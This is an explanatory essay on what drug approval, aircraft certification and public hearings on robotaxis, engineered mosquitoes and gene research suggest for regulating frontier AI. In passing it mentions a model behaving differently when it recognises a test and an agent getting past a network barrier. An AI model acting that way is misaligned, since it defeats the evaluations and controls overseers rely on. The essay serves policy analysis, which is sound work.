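Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve some drugs for serious diseases before the company proves that they help patients live longer or feel better. This policy, called accelerated approval, grew partly out of pressure from people with AIDS, many of whom would have died waiting for longer trials. The company has to show that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict the real benefit. For a cancer drug, this might be whether tumours shrink. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if the trial fails.

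Confirmatory trials for drugs given accelerated approval have often run late. In 2022, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted since 1992 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial had missed its original completion date.

Trials completed after a drug is approved don't always confirm that it helps patients. In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, trials had confirmed a benefit for only 43% of them. Removing a drug that doesn't work can also take years. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth. In 2019, a large trial found that it didn't work, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

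A company has little reason to hurry a trial that could force it to withdraw a drug it is already selling. In December 2022, Congress therefore let the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and made withdrawal faster. An AI company that promises to finish its tests after launch has the same incentive to delay. The promise would be more reliable if missing the deadline automatically required the company to restrict access to the product.

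### How aircraft are certified

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an airliner's design, the factory's production system and each finished aircraft. To certify the design, the FAA and the manufacturer first agree on which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets them. The manufacturer then provides calculations and the results of ground and flight tests.

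A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation works only if no single fault can disable both sensors and the aircraft can fly safely with one.

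The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' own employees to check work on its behalf. Around 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to this programme, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its A320 airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in 2011 it decided to put new engines on the 737. The FAA certified the resulting plane, the 737 MAX, in 2017 as a modification of a design it had first approved in 1967.

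The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

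In its final report in September 2020, the House transportation committee found that competition with Airbus had pressured Boeing's staff to save time and money. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to switch pilots to the 737 MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training, so it had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

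The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. The House committee found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about problems but did not tell the agency. It also found that FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts.

**Disclosure.** In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know this. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the change. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022.

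The FAA also had a chance to act between the crashes. After the first, it calculated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't correct the software. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a patch, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

The MAX was a serious failure in a system with an otherwise excellent record. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. Pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit, so this record doesn't show how much certification contributed. In 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating but required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. It also gave the FAA more control over who acts on its behalf and introduced penalties for managers who interfere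 with those people.

AI companies also compete closely and let their own staff judge most of the tests, but those staff usually lack even the formal duty to a regulator that Boeing's employees had.

### Two institutes on AI

Two research institutes have examined the FDA in detail as a template for regulating AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts. It compares large general-purpose AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and concludes that the models are at least as complex and may be as dangerous.

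The British institute's central idea is an approval gate, a point at which the developer has to prove that a product is safe enough to continue. A gate works best once a risk can be detected but before it can spread. The institute therefore wants one gate before a general-purpose model is released and another before companies use the model in high-risk fields such as healthcare. Regulators would start with light requirements and strict disclosure, then set firmer standards as they learned more.

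*An FDA for AI?*, published by Tech Policy Press, says AI regulation often leaves the burden of proof on the regulator. An approval gate would shift that burden to the company, which could not release its product until it had provided enough evidence.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, is more doubtful about requiring approval for the model itself before release. It doesn't take a position on whether the country needs a new AI agency. It argues that the FDA's methods suit particular applications better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list and test every use of such a model. For these models, it suggests borrowing from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system.

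AI Now also thinks AI policy focuses too much on safety and too little on whether products work. A hospital can't sensibly accept a small risk of error from diagnostic software until it knows how many patients the software helps. Drug approval made companies produce this kind of evidence, and AI Now considers that one of the FDA's main achievements.

Whether approval should be required for the model or the application depends on the danger. A model's ability to break into computers exists before anyone builds an application with it, so officials can test the model. A hiring system's fairness to applicants depends on the employer's data and how managers use the results, so testing the model alone would reveal little.

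Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, in an article AI Now quotes, call licensing and an "FDA for algorithms" a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Responding to Hinton in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي*, the AI analyst Alan al-Qareh argues that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while an AI model is out of date in six months. Hinton had said it costs about $1 billion to convince the FDA, which al-Qareh says only the largest companies could afford. Al-Qareh would make AI companies buy insurance and pay for the harm they cause.

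These are good objections to copying drug trials, which would make little sense for a product with such a short life, but they are weaker against a quick review of a few dangerous abilities. The FDA takes only 30 days to decide whether human trials may begin. But the Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that compliance costs could favour large companies, and suggests lighter requirements for small ones with fewer users.

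### How far the comparison holds

| Feature | New drug | Airliner | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated use | Yes, on the label | Yes, within set operating limits | Only in some applications |
| A measurable endpoint | Yes, agreed before the trial | Yes, including maximum failure rates | For some dangers, such as hacking |
| A stable product | Yes | Mostly, and major changes need approval | No |
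| A countable harm | Often | Yes | Seldom |
| A regulator with expertise | Yes | Yes, with heavy reliance on manufacturers | To a small extent |

Officials can't weigh a model's total benefits against its total harms without a stated use, but they can still require evidence for a specific application. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for serious consideration of approval for frontier AI, notes that the FDA had already approved over 800 medical devices that use AI. Drug regulation also includes prescriptions, which let doctors give patients drugs that would be too dangerous on open sale. OpenAI's Daybreak programme restricts access to hacking tools in a similar way, but the seller also decides who qualifies.

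Many AI tests measure a surrogate endpoint. OpenAI counted how many jailbreaks GPT-6 Astra refused, but nobody knows how well that count predicts the number of attacks criminals will carry out with the model, which is the outcome that matters. Experience with accelerated drug approval suggests checking such measures against real incidents after release. Officials and companies can also agree on the measure before testing begins, so that a company can't choose the most flattering result afterwards. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

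Unlike an approved pill, an AI model may change every few weeks after release. The FDA already lets developers of medical software describe planned updates in advance and then make those updates without new approval. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could have corrected a chatbot's dates without another review, but it might have needed one to train GPT-4o on a new signal from users' ratings.

Regulators can also miss large changes if they compare each new product only with the one before it. The FDA clears many medical devices because they resemble an approved device, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that over several generations such devices can drift far from the original. The 737 MAX was likewise an amended version of a 50-year-old design. Anthropic has defended a release partly by comparing the new model with one already in use. If each new AI model were 5% more capable than the last,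 and reviewers treated each as equivalent to its predecessor, the fifteenth would be about twice as capable as the one they originally examined. Reviewers could catch this gradual change by also comparing each model with the last one they tested in full.

AI harms are harder to count than plane crashes, because a person who loses money to an AI-assisted fraud may never learn that AI was involved. No one can estimate the rate of an AI disaster that has never happened, either, since there are no past cases to count and a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates from which to calculate it. Aviation's practice of learning from near misses should still work for AI. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and others report dangerous situations that did not end in an accident. A comparable near miss for AI is an agent getting past a network barrier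 without doing damage.

AI regulation lags furthest behind in expertise. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the FDA has about 18,000 employees and had a budget of about $8 billion in 2023, about 800 times the budget of the American government's AI testing centre. Company fees provide around half of the FDA's budget. AI Now warns that this gives the industry influence, because the agency has to discuss its budget with the companies that pay. The FDA built up much of its knowledge by reviewing applications, so an AI regulator could start by reviewing a few models and learn as it went.

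Until then, officials would have to rely on companies for most testing, as the FAA does. They could still keep the final judgment on the most dangerous abilities and require companies to hand over every unfavourable result, as Boeing should have done with its ten-second simulator test.

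## What robotaxis, engineered mosquitoes and gene research show about public hearings

Companies and officials decide whether to allow a new drug or aircraft, with little public involvement. Outsiders had a formal role in three other cases. San Francisco could object to robotaxis, voters in the Florida Keys held a referendum on engineered mosquitoes, and residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, sat on a board that judged gene research.

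### Robotaxis in California

Two state agencies have to approve a paid robotaxi service in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service.

| Stage | DMV permit | CPUC permit | What the company may offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Testing | Drivered pilot | Free rides |
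| Testing without one | Driverless testing | Driverless pilot | Free rides, with a remote operator in contact with the car |
| General service | Deployment | Drivered or driverless deployment | Paid and shared rides |

Passengers in a pilot must explicitly consent, according to Streetsblog California's *California Readying Rules for Automated Vehicle Ride-Hailing* (2020). For general service, the company needs the DMV's deployment permit before it can get the CPUC's, and a driverless service also needs a passenger safety plan, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

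The public's main chance to object comes when a company applies to the CPUC for general service by filing a request called an advice letter. Anyone can file a protest within 20 days, and the company can reply. The commission's staff then draft a decision, the public comments on the draft, and the commissioners vote. But a protest can't rely on policy objections if the request follows rules the commission has already made. A resident who wants no robotaxis in the city at all therefore needed to object several years earlier, when the commission was making those rules.

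Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, applied in November 2021 to charge for rides in driverless cars. Disability Rights California protested, Cruise (2021) replied in December, and the commission approved the application in June 2022. At first, Cruise could run only 30 cars, at night and in part of San Francisco.

In December 2022, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, asked to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. Cruise made the same request. City officials objected that the cars stopped in traffic and obstructed firefighters, who had recorded more than 50 incidents in 2023. Blind residents were among those who spoke in favour. After postponing the vote twice and listening to hours of comments, the commission approved both requests on 10 August 2023 by 3 votes to 1. Waymo had waited eight months, according to the filing dates in CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous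 Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*.

San Francisco asked for a rehearing of the Waymo decision. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, and two other local bodies complained that the decision set no limits on area, hours or fleet size, and did not require Waymo to report when its cars obstructed the street. They also called the advice letter process inadequate, though SFMTA (2020) had earlier applauded the plan to use it. The city may have changed its mind because it lost, or because it had discovered how few arguments the process allowed it to make.

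On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The DMV said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it did not receive the rest until 13 October. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the end, and that Cruise's staff had not told them about the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the car pull over. A year later, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the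 robotaxi business in December 2024.

The city had objected to robotaxis blocking streets and fire engines, not to what a car does after it hits someone, so the hearing did not reveal this fault. The DMV limited the damage because it could stop every Cruise robotaxi in the state, but it took 22 days to act, partly because it did not know what had happened.

Waymo kept its permits and grew. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The best-known safety figures also come from Waymo. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, and the company estimated that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. Outsiders can check part of this because companies have to report crashes to the federal government, but Waymo's researchers chose the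 comparison with human drivers. The distance is also too short to compare deaths. At the American average of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, one or two deaths would be expected if humans had driven that far.

San Francisco complained mainly about obstruction, and Waymo's record does not fully resolve that complaint. In December 2025, a power cut put out many of the city's traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service that evening.

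The state has since adopted some of the controls that San Francisco wanted. Under rules of April 2026, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Previously, it could only suspend a company entirely or ask it to make changes. Since July, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

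### Mosquitoes in the Florida Keys

Oxitec, a British company, breeds male *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes with a gene that kills some or all of their young. The males don't bite. They mate with wild females, so the next generation is smaller. The species spreads dengue and Zika. The Florida Keys Mosquito Control District wanted to test Oxitec's insects in Key Haven, a small suburb of Key West.

The FDA reviewed the plan in 2016 and found no significant environmental risk. The district's elected board then asked voters for their opinion that November. Science & Enterprise's *Florida Voters Give Split Decision on GM Mosquitoes* (2016) gives the number of voters, and ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* (2016) reports that the two ballots were worded similarly.

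| Area | Voters | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe County, which includes the Keys | About 40,500 | 58% | 42% |
| Key Haven, the planned site | 643 | 35% | 65% |

Residents of Key Haven, the proposed site, opposed the mosquito trial, while the county as a whole, where most people lived elsewhere, supported it. It isn't obvious which result should have been followed, because the whole county stood to gain from less disease, but the first experiment would have taken place in Key Haven residents' gardens.

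The votes were not binding, but most board members had promised to respect them, according to Cayman Compass. Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward* reported that the board approved a contract with Oxitec by 3 votes to 2. The board's chairman, Phil Goodman, thought Key Haven's voters had received bad information, but told KFF Health News (2016) that he expected the board to find another site. The referendum therefore seems to have moved the trial without stopping it.

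In 2017 the FDA handed responsibility for insects of this kind to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and Oxitec later applied to test a newer strain, OX5034. The gene in the 2016 strain, OX513A, was meant to kill young of both sexes. The gene in OX5034 kills only females, so male descendants can carry it for a few generations. The county did not hold another referendum when the strain changed.

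The EPA invited comments on the new application for 30 days in 2019. Opponents counted 31,174 comments against the release and 56 for it. Those numbers are poor evidence of public opinion, since campaigners can flood a comment period and the county had voted in favor. The EPA issued a permit in May 2020, and Florida's agriculture department and the mosquito board also approved the release that year.

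The EPA required Oxitec to keep its releases away from sewage plants and other likely sources of tetracycline, an antibiotic that stops the gene from killing. *Regulation of genetically engineered (GE) mosquitoes as a public health tool* points out that females of the older strain could survive and spread disease if there were enough tetracycline in the environment.

Oxitec set out its first boxes of mosquito eggs in April 2021 on private properties on Vaca, Cudjoe and Ramrod Keys. The first test would release up to 12,000 males a week for 12 weeks, while staff monitored similar places where none were released, according to Milius in Science News. Nearby households put out traps so Oxitec could see how far the insects flew. Oxitec released nearly five million mosquitoes during that stage of the project, according to ISAAA's *Oxitec Reports Results of First US Trial of GM Mosquitoes*.

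Researchers collected more than 22,000 eggs from the traps and hatched them in a laboratory. The modified insects glow under a certain light, so the researchers could identify them. Every female that carried the gene died before adulthood. The gene disappeared from the wild after two to three months, and the researchers found it only within 400 metres of the boxes, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

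These results support Oxitec's claims about how the gene works, but they come from Oxitec itself and don't show that anyone avoided dengue. After a third season, the FKMCD-Oxitec Mosquito Project's *Florida Keys Mosquito Control District-Oxitec Mosquito Project Reaches Successful Conclusion* (2023) claimed that the males can reduce the local mosquito population, but the effect on disease remains unmeasured.

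The property owners had agreed to host the boxes, but a mosquito that flies 400 metres crosses many neighbouring properties, and the people there had not necessarily agreed.

Almost four and a half years passed between the referendum and the first release. The change of regulator and the new strain account for much of that time. In the meantime, Oxitec tested OX5034 in four neighbourhoods of a Brazilian city for 11 months, as *New self-sexing Aedes aegypti strain eliminates barriers* describes, so the Florida delay did not stop work on the technology. The delay may have harmed residents of the Keys, where about 70 people caught dengue locally in 2020, but nobody knows whether a small trial would have prevented any of those cases.

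### Gene research in Cambridge

In 1976, Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join DNA from different organisms. It would have P3 containment, the second strictest of four levels in the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Some Harvard biologists thought this was unsafe in a crowded city. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings.

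In July, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the two strictest levels, according to *Current Opinion*, an account by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who had raised the alarm. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

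Sullivan (1976) explained his choice of members in a letter to the council. He rejected a board with supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a board of scientists, since they disagreed about the hazards and he doubted he could find any without a fixed view. He named nine residents:

- the city's health commissioner, as chair
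- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board
- a structural engineer
- a businessman who had been mayor
- a former city councillor
- a member of a neighbourhood committee
- Sheldon Krimsky, who worked on environmental policy at Tufts University

The board was not a random sample, and at least one member may have already had a view on the research. In *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), MIT historian Robin Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People. But none of the nine members did the research in question or depended on it for a living.

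Members could hire consultants and ask for laboratory plans and the universities' safety reports. Sullivan had originally given them two months. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. The biologist Phillip Sharp invited them to MIT to explain what its scientists planned to do, according to *From Controversy to Cure*. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that, in all, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

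In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra rules. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that in February the council rejected the mayor's proposal for a complete ban and then unanimously adopted the board's recommendations. The city prohibited experiments that needed P4 containment and set up a permanent committee to oversee the rest. According to the National Library of Medicine, universities had to include laboratory technicians on their safety committees and give workers safety training.

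The process took less than eight months, but it disrupted some research. Scheffler describes Harvard biologists looking for laboratory space at MIT and in New York. Walter Gilbert, who later won a Nobel Prize, went to a British biological warfare laboratory to clone a gene. The moratorium caused only part of this delay, because Harvard had not finished building its new laboratory. City inspectors toured it in October 1978 (Chira, 1978, *Cambridge Biohazards Group Inspects Recently Constructed DNA Laboratory*).

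The process seemed to build trust. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board. When the biotechnology company Biogen asked to expand in Cambridge in 1982, no residents came to the hearings to oppose it. The board wasn't the only reason, since Biogen was also promising jobs and tax revenue to a city that had lost much of its industry.

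Biogen's internal documents are better evidence because the company was not writing for the public. An executive accepted that Cambridge had stricter rules than other places but preferred it because "the battle […] has been fought" there. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, had tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up when residents objected and officials considered a ban. Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and the rules alone probably would not have attracted it. Still, this is good evidence that a company may prefer strict rules it can rely on to lenient ones that may change.

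The board's work had gaps. George Church, who took part in the early research and is now a Harvard professor, says the debate ignored the possibility that someone would deliberately make a dangerous organism. The first ordinance was written for university experiments, not factories. The council repealed it by accident in 1978, and nobody seems to have acted on this until Biogen asked the city in 1980 what rules it would have to follow.

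### What the hearings changed

| | Robotaxis | Mosquitoes | Gene research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' power | To protest and comment | To vote, without binding the board | To make a recommendation to the council |
| Go-ahead | Unchanged | Probably unchanged | Allowed, with the most dangerous work prohibited |
| Conditions | Few at first, more in 2026 | A different site | Extra safety rules and a permanent committee |
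| Delay from public input | About six weeks of postponed votes | Unclear | Up to seven months |
| An important gap | What the car did after a collision | The strain that Oxitec eventually used | Deliberate misuse |

Public input affected the conditions placed on each technology more than whether it was allowed. None of the three processes stopped a technology altogether, although Cambridge's ban on P4 work did stop some experiments. This offers some reassurance to a company that fears a public veto. In Cambridge, the mayor wanted a ban and the moratorium passed by one vote, so the city is a poor example for a sceptic who argues that officials ask the public only when they already expect to go ahead.

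The Cambridge board probably had more influence because it had time to learn and a definite question to answer, and because the research could not go ahead while it deliberated. Speakers at the robotaxi hearing had about a minute each. Voters in the Keys could only vote yes or no, so they couldn't ask for a smaller trial or an independent check of the results.

Trust does not always depend on a hearing. In polls by GrowSF, a local political group, support for robotaxis among San Francisco voters rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025. The city had lost the vote, but many residents had since ridden in the cars or seen them every day. Supporters of early release can fairly cite this increase, though people might have felt differently if Cruise had been the company that survived.

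Staging helped in all three places because some part of each project stayed small while people learned. California could suspend one company's cars without stopping its rivals. Oxitec's gene died out close to the boxes. In June 1982, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Biogen said the bacteria were not dangerous, and its president sampled water from the sewers. The company was then asking to grow bacteria at 100 times the volume the city allowed, so a similar mistake at the new plant could have released far more.

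### Where AI differs

Cambridge could impose a moratorium because the laboratory was inside the city. An AI company can release a hosted model in most of the world on the same day, from servers far from its users. A city could refuse to let its own hospitals and schools use the model, but this would not protect them from a criminal elsewhere who used it. Even in 1977, the Cambridge councillor Barbara Ackermann argued that banned scientists would do the work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

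An AI release also has no local electorate. Officials in the Keys had to choose between the opinions of 643 people and those of 40,500. A model that can attack hospital computers puts people in every country at risk, and no election could include them all. A panel chosen by lot would be more practical, but the organisers would still have to decide which countries to draw it from.

AI models also change much faster than hearings can proceed. In Cambridge, nearly eight months passed between the first hearing and the ordinance. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in eleven weeks, so a similar board that began work when GPT-6 Astra launched would have reported long after its replacement came out. The same problem arose over several years when Oxitec changed its mosquito strain.

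Cambridge dealt with this by making rules for levels of containment rather than particular experiments, so scientists could begin a new experiment without another public debate. Rules for AI could apply to any model with a certain ability, whatever its version. Someone would need to update them, as Cambridge did when companies wanted to work on an industrial scale.

A company can withdraw a hosted model, much as the DMV took Cruise's cars off the road. It cannot recall copies of open weights, and those copies do not die out after three generations as Oxitec's mosquitoes do.

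Any public body that judges AI would also need the right to see the company's evidence. The Cambridge board could ask for laboratory plans and safety reports before it made a recommendation. California's regulators had the power to suspend Cruise but could not make a sound decision until they had seen the end of the video.
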